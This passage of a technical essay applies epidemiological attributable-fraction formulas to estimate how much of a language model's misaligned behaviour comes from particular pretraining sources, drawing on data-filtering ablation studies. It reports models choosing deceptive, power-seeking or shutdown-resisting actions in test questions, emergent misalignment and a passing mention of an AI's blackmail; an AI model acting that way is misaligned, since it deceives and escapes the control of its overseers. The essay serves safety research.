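Levin's formula assumes the same baseline rate, *b*, for exposed and unexposed units. In the example, a third of the covered prompts are contentious, compared with one in eleven of the uncovered prompts. Without the source, the model would have misbehaved on 13.3% of the covered prompts and 12% of all prompts. With the adjusted relative risk, Levin's formula in effect applies the 12% baseline to the covered prompts, so it gives 27 excess cases in a total of 147, instead of 30 in 150. Miettinen's formula starts from the 90 cases that actually occurred among covered prompts, and that number already reflects how contentious those prompts are.

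Levin's formula can also overestimate a source's share. Flegal (2014), in *Bias in calculation of attributable fractions using relative risks from non-smokers only*, constructs a population in which being overweight raises the risk of death by 20% and smoking triples it. Overweight people in this population are much less likely to smoke. The formula attributes 9.1% of deaths to overweight, but the true figure is 7.4%. Similarly, it would attribute too much bad behaviour to a source that mostly covers subjects on which models behave well.

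Rockhill, Newman and Weinberg (1998), in a commentary on the misuse of attributable fractions that Flegal quotes, called this combination of Levin's formula with an adjusted relative risk "probably the most common error". The error is understandable because adjusting for confounders is normally right, and the prevalence of an exposure is easier to find in published work than its prevalence among cases. Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes*, restate that the combination is valid only if there is no confounding or the exposure has no effect. Despite such warnings, *Predictors of fertility preservation awareness and willingness among college students* (2026) puts adjusted odds ratios into Levin's formula. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the Global Burden of Disease project, the largest user of attributable fractions,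 also relies on the formula.

Epidemiologists disagree about how much this bias matters. Ferguson and colleagues think it is generally small compared with the errors in measuring exposures and diseases. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, cite simulations with errors of around 20%, which they consider too large to ignore. The size of the bias depends partly on how common the exposure is. In the example, Levin's formula underestimates the true share by 8%. If the source covered only 2% of the prompts and both relative risks stayed the same, the formula would underestimate it by 18%. Most sources that can be named are small, so the bias is likely to be worse for them than for smoking or high blood pressure.

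Fortunately, anyone with results for individual prompts can count how many of the failures are on covered subjects, and then has no need of Levin's formula. A researcher who has only summary figures can work out the proportion from the prevalence and the crude relative risk, RR_U:

π_c = π·RR_U / [1 + π(RR_U − 1)]

This gives 0.60 in the example. The adjusted relative risk then goes into the second part of Miettinen's formula as before.

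### When the effect differs between topics

So far the source has multiplied the rate of misbehaviour by 1.5 on every subject. Ferguson and colleagues also consider what happens if the last group's rate is 0.60 instead of 0.30. The source then triples the rate on contentious subjects and still multiplies it by 1.5 on the rest. There are 195 cases with the source and there would be 120 without it, so the true share is 75/195, or 0.385.

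If the source covered every prompt, the model would misbehave on 24% of them, twice the 12% without the source. But with this overall relative risk of 2, Miettinen's formula gives 0.346 and Levin's gives 0.31. This relative risk is too low for the covered prompts because contentious subjects, where the effect is strongest, make up a third of them but only a fifth of all prompts. The correct input to Miettinen's formula is the relative risk among the covered prompts alone, which is 2.25 because they produced 135 cases and would have produced 60 without the source. The formula then gives 0.385 again.

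Another way is to calculate the share for each kind of prompt and then average the shares. Hanley warns that the average must be weighted by the number of cases. The source accounts for 15 of the 95 cases on uncontentious subjects, or 16%, and 60 of the 100 on contentious ones, or 60%. Weighting these shares by cases gives the correct 38.5%, but weighting them by the number of prompts gives about 25%, because it counts the uncontentious subjects four times as heavily as the contentious ones even though they produced fewer cases.

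### More and less of the source

A source may mention one subject once and another ten thousand times. Hanley's second example has three levels of exposure, which we can again read as levels of coverage. Suppose the source doesn't mention the subjects of 50% of the prompts, covers those of 30% lightly and covers those of 20% heavily, with relative risks of 1, 1.4 and 1.7. For every 100 cases that would have occurred anyway, light coverage adds 12 and heavy coverage adds 14. The source's share is therefore 26/126, or 20.6%.

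Applying Levin's two-level formula to each kind of coverage and adding the results gives 23%, which is too high. Each calculation omits the other level's excess cases from its total, so it divides by too small a number. Hanley found this mistake in a published paper and in three more awaiting publication.

Ferguson and colleagues extend Miettinen's formula to any number of exposure levels, or to a continuous exposure such as the number of tokens on a subject. If *x* is the amount of exposure and RR(*x*) is the relative risk at that amount, the share is the average of (RR(*x*) − 1)/RR(*x*) over all the cases, provided RR(*x*) does not vary with the confounders.

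Merging the levels doesn't change the share calculated within one set of data. In Hanley's example, prompts with any coverage have a relative risk of 1.52 compared with the rest, and the share is still 20.6%. But applying the merged relative risk to other data can give the wrong share. Erren and Morfeld describe a case in which relative risks from Sweden gave a share of 25% for the United States with two levels of exposure, but 15% with three. Similarly, a relative risk for "covered" prompts in one corpus may not apply to another that covers the same subjects at ten times the length.

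A single training run has one value of *x*, the amount of the source in its corpus, and the share is (RR(*x*) − 1)/RR(*x*). The baseline for comparison can be a corpus that still contains some of the source. As Ferguson and O'Connell point out, nobody can have a body mass index of zero, and a very low one may be as harmful as a high one. Epidemiologists therefore often compare the actual exposure with the level at which the risk is lowest. A pretraining corpus with no general web text might be nearly as unrealistic as a body mass index of zero. Even when a source can be removed entirely, the results of *Safety Pretraining* suggest that zero may not be the safest amount.

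*Diseases due to unhealthy environments* (2016) takes a more practical approach and compares present exposures with achievable ones, based on the results of interventions or on levels that some populations had already reached. For a corpus, an achievable level could be the amount of the source that a real filter misses, or the smallest amount in any comparable model's corpus.

If the developer reduces the source without removing it, the *generalised impact fraction* gives the share of the behaviour that would disappear:

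(P(Y=1) − P(Yₓ=1)) / P(Y=1)

Here Yₓ is the outcome at the reduced level *x*. In the three-level example, reducing heavy coverage to light would remove 6 of the 126 cases, or 5%, while removing all coverage would remove 21%.

For a single model, one needs to know how the behaviour changes with the amount of text from the source. If Tice and colleagues had removed only half of the text about AI and the response were a straight line, misaligned choices would have fallen from 44.7% to about 38%, an impact fraction of 15%. If the first documents a model is trained on about a subject have the most effect, the rate might have fallen only to 42%, an impact fraction of 6%. Telling these two cases apart would take at least one more training run, with an intermediate amount of the text.

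### Text that lowers the behaviour

When a source makes the model behave better, the attributable fraction is negative and has no lower limit. For example, Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. By this formula, the documents account for (9 − 45)/9, or −400%, of the remaining misaligned choices, which is arithmetically correct but not very useful.

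The *prevented fraction* divides by the rate without the exposure instead:

(P(Y₀=1) − P(Y=1)) / P(Y₀=1)

For a single model, this is 1 − RR. The documents prevented (45 − 9)/45, or 80%, of the misaligned choices the model would otherwise have made.

Mansournia and Altman define a *preventable* fraction, the proportion of present cases that would disappear if every unit were exposed. A developer about to add the documents would calculate a preventable fraction of 80%, which would become the prevented fraction once they were added. The two fractions differ when only some units are exposed. If half of a group of models had trained on the documents and made misaligned choices 9% of the time, while the rest made them 45% of the time, the average rate would be 27%. The documents would already have prevented 40% of the misaligned choices that would have occurred without them (the prevented fraction),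 and giving them to the other models would prevent 67% of those that remain (the preventable fraction).

A prevented fraction doesn't measure a share of the cause. Seat belts prevent many deaths in crashes, including those caused by drunk drivers, but the number of deaths prevented doesn't show how many of the crashes were due to drink. Documents about well-behaved AIs might likewise counteract a tendency that came from science fiction, news reports or no particular text. The 80% and the 31% for the removed text therefore can't be compared as shares of the same total.

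### Misuses and defences

The commentary by Rockhill, Newman and Weinberg also covered errors of interpretation, with examples from breast cancer research. Madigan and colleagues (1995) estimated in *Proportion of breast cancer cases in the United States explained by well-established risk factors* that childlessness or a late first birth, higher income and a family history of the disease together accounted for about 41% of cases (95% confidence interval 2% to 80%). No health service could remove these exposures in any ordinary sense, so the figure doesn't measure what prevention could achieve. One case can also have several causes, so the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%. A share of about 25% for the main risk factors therefore doesn't mean that 75% of breast cancer is not understood, although Levine recounts that people have read it that way.

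The share also tends to grow as the definition of the exposure gets broader. Levine's extreme example is that being over 15 accounts for 100% of breast cancer. Similarly, a source defined as "text written by people" will account for nearly everything a language model does. The 31% in Tice and colleagues' experiment is the share for almost all discussion of AI, and the share for stories about AI villains alone could be much smaller. Stating the size of the source beside its share, here 9.3% of the pretraining data, helps readers see how broadly the source is defined.

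Erren and Morfeld object to calculating the share of cases due to an exposure before anyone has established that it is a cause. They criticise an estimate that shift work was responsible for 54% of work-related cancers among British women. When the estimate was published, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed shift work only as "probably carcinogenic". A precise percentage can make a doubtful cause look settled, and such figures attract headlines. A percentage for how much of Claude's blackmail is due to science fiction would have the same effect.

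Defenders value the measure because it combines the strength of an effect with how common the exposure is. *Population attributable fraction: planning of diseases prevention actions in Brazil* (Rezende and Eluf-Neto, 2016) calls it extremely useful to policymakers. The paper cites the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's observation that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Across many language models, a common source with a weak effect could likewise do more harm than a rare one with a strong effect. *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* (2019) adds that the fractions help researchers rank risk factors and inform public policy, even though the media often misreport them.

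*Disease proportions attributable to environment* (2007) is more sceptical, arguing that the population fraction on its own is of no use for research into causes. It recommends separating the fraction into the prevalence of the exposure and the attributable fraction among the exposed, because only the latter shows how much of the disease the exposure accounts for, and so whether to look for other causes. This objection has little force for a single language model, because the prevalence of exposure is 1 and the population fraction is therefore the same as the fraction among the exposed.

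The commentary's other objections do apply. Shares are relative, so a source that raises misbehaviour from 1% to 2% has a share of 50%, while one that raises it from 31% to 45% has a smaller share but does far more damage. Reporting the change in percentage points as well avoids that confusion. The commentary also warns against using shares to rank preventable causes, because they don't reflect the drawbacks of prevention. For example, technical writing about computers might have a larger share of some bad behaviour than an obscure forum, but a developer might still filter the forum first because the model needs the technical writing to program.

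## Retraining the model without the source

Every formula for a source's share uses the rate at which the model would have misbehaved without the source. Developers can measure that rate by retraining the model from scratch without the source, which is called a full ablation. Few researchers have done this with sizable models, because the second run costs as much as the first. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, and the leading models are far larger.

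### How to run a full ablation

The developer first needs a rule for recognising the source, and should test it on documents that people have labelled by hand. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, of which 230 discussed misaligned AI or showed other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They then built a blocklist that had to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. A single term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer" (the design behind most language models) was enough to remove a document. Other terms counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills".

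A keyword list like this removes much more than stories about killer robots. The twenty keywords that triggered it most often were mainly machine-learning terms, and it also removed a news report of a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The estimated share of behaviour is for all the documents the list removes, so the developer should describe the source as all of those documents.

The removed text then has to be replaced. Tice and colleagues used randomly chosen repeats of documents that had passed the filter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology and replaced it with documents that a word list had flagged but a trained classifier had then judged harmless. This kept the amount of scientific writing about the same, so the comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of dangerous biology alone. Random replacements would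 have added the effect of having less science.

Repeating text can itself affect a model. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the researchers repeated 219 million tokens of safety text to fill a stretch of 500 million tokens. To check whether the repetition mattered, they trained again with a single pass through the text and found most of the same effect. In a full ablation, the developer could train a control model on a corpus in which repeats replace a random 9% of the text. Any difference between the control and the original would have to come from repetition or chance.

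Both models need the same design, number of tokens, training settings and post-training. Tice and colleagues mostly followed this, but saved money on the unfiltered model by starting from one that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained. That model favoured one answer position more than the models Tice and colleagues pretrained themselves, including some that also trained on the ordinary writing about AI. Part of its difference from the filtered model may therefore not come from the filter.

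The developer should then repeat both runs with new random seeds and test every model on unrelated abilities as well as the target behaviour. A general loss of ability would suggest that the filter had damaged the model, and that damage alone may change how often the model misbehaves. Tice and colleagues found little sign of damage. Across seven ability tests after post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% and the filtered model 48%. The largest drop, from 33% to 28%, was on a test of handling the letters within words.

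The tests also need checking against the source, because removing a source that contains the test questions also removes their answers. *Similar Models Learn Differently* found 196 of one benchmark's 1,000 prompts in its safety text and excluded them from the results.

### Removing writing about AI

Tice and colleagues end pretraining with 50 billion tokens of better-chosen text, a stage they call *midtraining*. Their blocklist flagged 7.88% of this text and 9.30% of the 500 billion tokens of web text before it. The table shows how often the most relevant models made misaligned choices before post-training. "Aligned" and "misaligned" documents are invented texts about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs, respectively.

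| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered corpus | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Full corpus, misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Full corpus, aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered corpus, aligned documents throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Full corpus, aligned documents in a final extra stage | 0.9% | 0.6% |
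| Filtered corpus, aligned documents in a final extra stage | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The removed text accounts for 31% of the misaligned choices on the article questions, as calculated earlier, and (39.6 − 21.7)/39.6, or 45%, on the textbook questions. Pooling all 4,174 questions gives 36%. Tice and colleagues publish the rates but not these shares.

The calculation assumes that the removed text is the only reason the two models differ, so chance differences between runs, the repeated text and the older starting point of the unfiltered model must all have negligible effects. It also assumes that the blocklist caught nearly all the writing about AI, and it counts every misaligned choice as a sign of the model's tendencies, even when the model was guessing. The estimate also varies with the test. It was 31% on one set of questions and 45% on the other, even though both sets describe similar dilemmas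 and came from the same question-writing model.

### Adding text is not the reverse of removing it

Instead of removing a source, a developer could add more of it and see how much worse the behaviour gets. This takes much less compute if the addition comes late in training, but the results above suggest that it would give a poor estimate of the source's share of the behaviour.

The misaligned documents made up about 1% of the training text. For each article question, Tice and colleagues had generated an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and behaved badly. Adding these documents raised the rate on those questions by only six points and had almost no effect on the textbook questions, whereas removing the ordinary writing about AI had lowered the two rates by 14 and 18 points. The first documents on a subject may have the most effect, and the ordinary corpus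 already contained plenty. A ceiling on the test can't explain the small increase, because misaligned documents late in training pushed the rate above 70%.

The aligned documents had a far larger effect, lowering the article rate by 36 points, and they also changed the effect of the filter. Without them, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points, which was 31% of the misaligned choices. When they were spread throughout training, filtering lowered it by only five points, but this was 54% of the remaining misaligned choices. When they were added in a final extra stage, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. These last differences are small, but the share due to ordinary writing about AI clearly depends on what else is in the corpus. The 31% applies to a corpus without documents about well-behaved AIs added on purpose.

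The kind of text also matters. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents based on the test scenarios. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story are about plot and scenery, and that a small model may struggle to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about shutdown. The same might be true of stories about bad AIs, in which case technical writing and news could account for more of the 31% than science fiction does. Settling this would require retraining the model with only the fiction removed.

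### The share after post-training

Post-training lowered the share on the article questions from 45% to between 12% and 23%, depending on the instruction. The textbook questions show the same pattern from a higher starting point. The table uses rates that Tice and colleagues published, and the shares are again calculated from them.

| Instruction | Full corpus | Filtered corpus | Share due to the removed text |
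|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the model's role | 29.2% | 24.6% | 16% |
| "You are an AI assistant" | 38.8% | 25.7% | 34% |
| "Helpful" added | 37.8% | 27.0% | 29% |
| "Helpful, honest, and harmless" | 31.3% | 23.1% | 26% |

The share fell because post-training improved the full-corpus model but not the filtered one. With no description of its role, the full-corpus model fell from 39.6% to 29.2%, while the filtered model rose slightly, from 21.7% to 24.6%. The safety data in post-training mostly concerned harmful user requests, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the tests concern AIs that deceive people or seek power. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have brought both models close to zero, leaving little of that behaviour to attribute.

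The model trained on misaligned documents throughout again did better than the ordinary model. On the textbook questions, with no description of its role, it chose the misaligned action 19% of the time after post-training, against 29% for the ordinary model. By the formula for a prevented fraction, the documents prevented 35% of the misaligned choices. But when the documents were added only in a final extra stage before post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 39% of the time after post-training, so the documents accounted for 25% of the misaligned choices.

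Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes a bad behaviour easier to suppress. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the model's rate of bad behaviour had already dropped sharply during the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, long before post-training, although the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up. Each result comes from one run, so some of it could be peculiar to that run.

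*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* also found an advantage in early exposure. It added safety data at different points in pretraining and then trained the finished models on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safeguards. In ordinary use, the models benefited most from safety data introduced at the start or a fifth of the way through. To estimate how much of a finished assistant's behaviour comes from a source, a developer should therefore retrain the model without the source for the whole of pretraining, then post-train both this model and the original. A test at an earlier stage could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

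Further training does not always erase the differences. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly the same as after post-training. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, by contrast, training on mathematics brought back a difference that post-training had hidden.

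Some misbehaviour showed no clear dependence on the source. Training a model on narrowly bad advice can make it behave badly in many other ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tice and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned. No version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the effect of pretraining data in a small artificial world where the researchers could set the exact fraction that was misaligned. The fraction hardly affected how widely misalignment spread for easy tasks, but for hard ones, a measure of spread relative to the original misbehaviour rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the fraction increased. The share due to pretraining text may therefore differ between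 kinds of misalignment in the same model.

### How uncertain is the 31%?

Tice and colleagues give standard errors of about two percentage points for the full-corpus model on the article questions and one point for the filtered model. These reflect only variation across the eight question formats, not between seeds.

An interval for the share therefore needs an assumption about seeds. Suppose that the rate for each recipe has a standard deviation of three percentage points between seeds. Let *p*₁ be the rate for the full corpus and *p*₀ the rate for the filtered one, so that the share is 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

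SE = √[(3/*p*₀)² + (3/*p*₁)²] = √[(3/30.9)² + (3/44.7)²] = 0.118

The logarithm of 30.9/44.7 is −0.369. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from −0.600 to −0.138. Converting these limits back gives ratios from 0.55 to 0.87, or a share of 13% to 45%. The same calculation for the textbook questions gives 25% to 60%. These intervals are wider than the earlier range of 19% to 42%, which treated three points as the furthest that either rate could move. With a standard deviation of three points, about a third of runs would be off by more than that.

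Using the published standard errors instead would give an interval of about 23% to 38%, which is narrower only because it leaves out the variation between runs. To get an interval that narrow while including the assumed variation between seeds, a developer would need about five runs of each model, which would cost $350,000 at $35,000 a run.

Under the same assumption, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3√2, or 4.2 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about eight points. The 14-point fall from filtering and the 36-point fall from aligned documents are larger than that. The six-point rise from misaligned documents could be due to chance, as could the four-point gap between the full-corpus and filtered models after post-training with no description of their role.

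The evidence is mixed on whether three points is realistic. Tice and colleagues cite *PolyPythias* (2025), which compared fifty pretraining runs, as evidence that training is fairly stable. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that measures of bias shift with the pretraining seed, and that earlier seed studies included no model trained to refuse requests. The stability found on school-style questions may therefore not extend to misalignment.

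Post-training adds its own random variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models finetuned on the same instructions with three different seeds. Some biases were consistent, but others were close to zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered the overall pattern. Post-training takes far less compute than pretraining, so a developer who can pretrain only one model with the source and one without it could still post-train each several times. Averaging those results would reduce the error from post-training, but it wouldn't show how much the results vary between pretraining runs.

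The best solution is to measure how much the same behaviour varies between seeds and between corpora. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examines social biases in ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differ only in their seeds, and in 25 one-billion-parameter models that differ in their data. If the behaviour varies as much between seeds as between corpora, a difference between two single runs is poor evidence about the data. The comparison would be cleaner if both sets of models were the same size.

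### Dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their models were the same size as those of Tice and colleagues and were trained on the same amount of text. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant papers, and their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of those terms. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage.

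The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, where a guess has a 25% chance of being right. Choosing the longest answer every time would have scored 46%, so they removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell from 43.0% with the full corpus to 35.4% with the strict filter. In a second format, the model never saw the options together, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to each answer. Accuracy in that format fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance.

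The removed text accounts for 42% of the model's above-chance accuracy in the first format and all of it in the second. The higher figure is probably closer to the text's true share of the model's knowledge, because in the first format the model can compare the options and may still find clues in their wording.

The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this training for far longer than models protected only by post-training. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas post-training tends to suppress knowledge that is still there. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had not removed their ability to use such information.

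Results on unrelated abilities suggest that a single run can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models, whose averages on four general tests ranged from 55.5% to 57.9%, close to the unfiltered model's 56.1%. But on one of these tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, two of the filtered models scored 47% and 54%. These two models differed only in how the researchers filtered and refilled the final 50 billion tokens. The refill may have helped, or the difference may be chance. If chance can move a score by seven points, a standard deviation of three points may be too low an estimate for some tests.

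O'Brien and colleagues tried adding text that contradicts the source. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the final stage of training, but found no convincing improvement over filtering. Training the filtered models on the false papers afterwards often raised their scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models better at spotting clues in the questions. Adding aligned documents had changed behaviour more than filtering did, so neither adding text nor filtering is better in general.

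### Text from a toxic forum

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an easily defined source, posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text, up to 25% of the total. Because they kept the amount of clean text fixed, the model without 4chan text trained on fewer tokens, but no replacement text could affect the result.

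Each run took at most 12 hours on 16 high-end chips, so the researchers could run two seeds for each of six mixtures. All twelve runs used about a ninth of the computing that Tice and colleagues used for one run. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100 (lower is better), for text the models generated in response to two sets of prompts.

| Stage | ToxiGen, no forum text | ToxiGen, 10% forum text | Real Toxicity Prompts, no forum text | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% forum text |
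|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| After training on sample conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before post-training, the forum text accounted for 16% of the toxicity score on ToxiGen and 32% on Real Toxicity Prompts. After post-training on pairs of answers with the better one marked, models with forum text were 29% less toxic than those without it on one test and 56% less toxic on the other. A developer who tested the models only before post-training would have removed the forum text and ended up with a more toxic assistant.

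The benefit of forum text levelled off at 10% to 15% and had begun to shrink by 20%. So whether the source's share is positive or negative depends on the stage of training, and the size of that share depends on how much of the source is used.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by the way models store concepts. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and some overlap because there are more concepts than separate directions. A concept that rarely appears in training may overlap heavily with others, which makes it hard to suppress without disturbing them. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of a rare pattern. In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers that read the internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately on average when the training data included forum text. Li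 and colleagues put more weight on the increase in the number of especially accurate components, because some methods of reducing toxicity act on those.

This account could also explain why the misaligned documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues had opposite effects before and after post-training. It fits less well with their main comparison, in which the model trained on ordinary writing about AI remained worse after post-training than the one trained on filtered data.

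O'Brien and colleagues propose distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a developer can filter it out by removing those documents. Tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, and a model may need some exposure to them to learn what to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, which did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models.

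The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is useful, but the evidence for it comes from different models, filters and tests. Choosing a misaligned action is also a tendency, and filtering the pretraining data reduced it both before and after post-training. A firmer test would start from one corpus and remove a body of knowledge in some training runs and a source of bad behaviour in others, with several random seeds for each removal.

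### What remains without the source

Removing every harmful example may still leave much of the harmful behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from image generators, which *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained from scratch on image sets with different proportions of unsafe material, including none. The models trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones. The rate was 9.6% when the researchers used SafeCLIP, a safety-tuned version of the component that encodes prompts, and 23.1% when they rebuilt the safe set from real web images.

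Those rates are estimates of P(Y₀=1), the rate of unsafe output without the source. Neither is close to zero, so the share of unsafe output that comes from unsafe training images is far below 100%. Real web images raised the rate even though they had passed the same safety filter, so the estimate can depend on which images remain. Later training on safe images alone raised the rate in every condition, so post-training can add to the behaviour as well as suppress it.

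*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that language models with 1.7 billion parameters could generalise from safe pretraining text to unsafe behaviour, and that filtering and rewriting the data did not prevent this. The researchers had more success when they inserted safety comments throughout the text, which taught the models to recognise unsafe material and stop.

Tice and colleagues' filtered model still chose the misaligned action on 31% of the article questions. Some of those choices were probably guesses, and some may be due to documents the blocklist missed. Others may come from writing about people who deceive their supervisors or try to keep their jobs, which no filter for writing about AI would remove.

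## Using smaller models and partial reruns

Because full ablations take so much compute, most researchers who experiment with changing the training text do so on a smaller scale. Some rerun a short stretch of the original training with altered text. Others train much smaller models from scratch, called *proxy models*, and assume that a large model would respond to the change in the same way. A few build artificial languages simple enough for them to control everything a model learns. All of these experiments produce a second model to test. But they measure how much of the behaviour comes from the data only for one stretch of training, a small model or an artificial language, and the developer needs that estimate for the full model.

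### Rerunning one stretch of training

The recipe of Nadkarni and colleagues needs saved copies of the partly trained model, called *checkpoints*, and the training text in its original order. It also needs the saved state of the *optimiser*, the program that decides how far each training step moves each parameter. The optimiser keeps a memory of earlier steps, so restarting without it would change the result by itself. The steps are:

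1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint.
2. In the batch of text just before that checkpoint, find the documents that may have produced the behaviour on those items.
3. Edit those documents or replace them.
4. Go back to the checkpoint before the batch, restore the optimiser, and train through the altered batch, keeping everything else the same.
5. Compare the result with a model that went through the original batch.

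The researchers applied this to the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models from the open OLMo 2 family. They tested simple facts, such as that Picasa is a product of Google. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model ranked the right answer highest and continued to do so at every later checkpoint they tested. They reran 500 training steps of the smaller model or 150 of the larger one, early in pretraining, when the models learn most of these facts. They replaced the documents they removed with documents from the next batch, and over 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals.

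One hypothesis was that a model learns a fact from documents that mention both the fact's subject and its object. Replacing all such documents, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch, lowered accuracy. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned *either* the subject or the object, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the batch, the learning disappeared. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the larger replacement had not simply damaged the model.

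Documents that mention both names therefore account for only part of the learning in that batch. The model may have learned the rest from earlier batches, or from chains of documents that link the two names through a third. The form of the sentences seems to matter little, since accuracy fell about as much when the replacements stated the same type of fact about other subjects as when they were random.

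### How the search for documents changes the share

Exam questions often contain no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by their similarity to each question and its answer. A keyword method scored documents by the words they shared with the question, and an embedding method used a neural network to convert each document and question into lists of numbers and compared the lists. The researchers then replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question.

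On SciQ, a set of science questions, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% after an unaltered rerun, 48.3% after the keyword replacement and 59.4% after the embedding replacement. The baseline was 25.0%. The model scored 64.8 points above the baseline after the unaltered rerun, and the keyword replacement lowered its score by 41.5 points, so the documents found by keyword account for 64% of what it had learned. The documents found by embedding account for 47%. The table gives the same calculation for all the published results, including those for two other question sets, MMLU and OpenBookQA.

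| Questions | 1B, keyword | 1B, embedding | 7B, keyword | 7B, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22% | 6% | 66% | 48% |
| OpenBookQA | 30% | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| SciQ | 64% | 47% | 54% | 46% |

The keyword method gives the larger share in all six comparisons, although each comparison uses the same questions and the same stretch of training for both methods. It was probably better at finding the right documents. When GPT-5 judged samples of the top-ranked documents, it found more relevant ones with the keyword method on every question set. Neither method was very accurate. Between 10% and 61% of the sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the method and the question set.

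The 64% is the share for documents that a keyword search ranks highly. The search can miss other documents that teach the answers, so the share for all of them could be larger. It is likely to miss more when the behaviour is broad, because a document that encourages deception, for example, may share no words with the test prompt.

The share for MMLU is three times as large in the 7-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one, but model size may not be the reason. The researchers intervened at a different point in training and for a different number of steps in each model, and each model had its own set of newly learned questions.

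### Luck in the choice of test items

The original run scored 100% on these test items because the researchers chose only items it had answered correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, so when Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training with the same text, the models scored only 78% to 90%. Similarly, when doctors select patients for high blood pressure at one visit, they find lower readings at the next without any treatment, because some of the patients had an unusually high reading on the first day.

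Comparing the altered run with the original instead of with an unaltered rerun would count this loss of luck as an effect of the documents. On OpenBookQA, the larger model scored 78.0% after an unaltered rerun and 65.3% after the keyword replacement, with a baseline of 27.6%. The replacement therefore removed 25% of the unaltered rerun's gain over the baseline, which is the share in the table. Using the original score of 100% in place of 78.0% would give 48%.

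The bias also works in the other direction. The researchers tried to make models learn facts early by moving relevant documents into an earlier batch, so they chose questions the models did not yet answer correctly. After unaltered reruns, the models scored 12% to 21% on these questions, worse than the baseline. Moving the documents still had a large effect, and with the keyword method, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SciQ rose from 12% to 59%.

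Unaltered reruns correct the comparison, but the estimate still applies only to the selected questions, which the model learned during one particular batch. That batch probably mattered more for them than for most questions. A developer who wants the share for a whole test should also include questions the model learned earlier, later or never.

The reruns also differed from one another, even though they started from the same point and used the same text in the same order. The researchers put this down to the way training divides its calculations among many chips. On the selected items, the standard deviation between unaltered reruns ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points. This suggests that the three points assumed earlier for Tice and colleagues' misalignment rates were not excessive, since that figure also has to allow for different seeds, though newly learned answers may be unusually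 unstable. The larger model's eight-point fall on OpenBookQA after the embedding replacement is fairly weak evidence of any effect, because with three reruns on each side its standard error is about three points.

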